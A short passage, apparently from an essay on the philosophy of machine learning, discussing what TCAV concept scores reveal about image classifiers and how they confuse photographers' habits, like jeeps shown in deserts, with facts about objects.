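A score that passes these tests shows that the network has learned a regularity in its training photographs, which may not be true of the things photographed. Stripes are part of a zebra, but an arm in a photograph of a dumbbell isn't part of the dumbbell. Huang and colleagues found that a city background was influential for several kinds of vehicle in GoogLeNet but not for jeeps, and noticed that the jeep photographs showed deserts and woodland. The network had apparently learned where people photograph jeeps. A TCAV score can't distinguish such a habit of photographers from a fact about zebras, because the network learns both from the same pictures. People tell them apart using what they already know about animals and cars.

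In Räz's sense, knowledge about zebras would include relations such as "zebras are striped animals". The TCAV score covers only a small part of this, because it shows that stripes count as evidence for a zebra but not that the network represents a zebra as an animal with stripes. One way to look for the rest is to show the network combinations that the photographs never contained, such as a zebra-shaped animal with spots or a striped sofa. In the experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues, Inception V3 recognised loose pieces of coat as zebras, but this is a weaker test because a person who had to choose one of 1,000 labels for them would probably also say "zebra".
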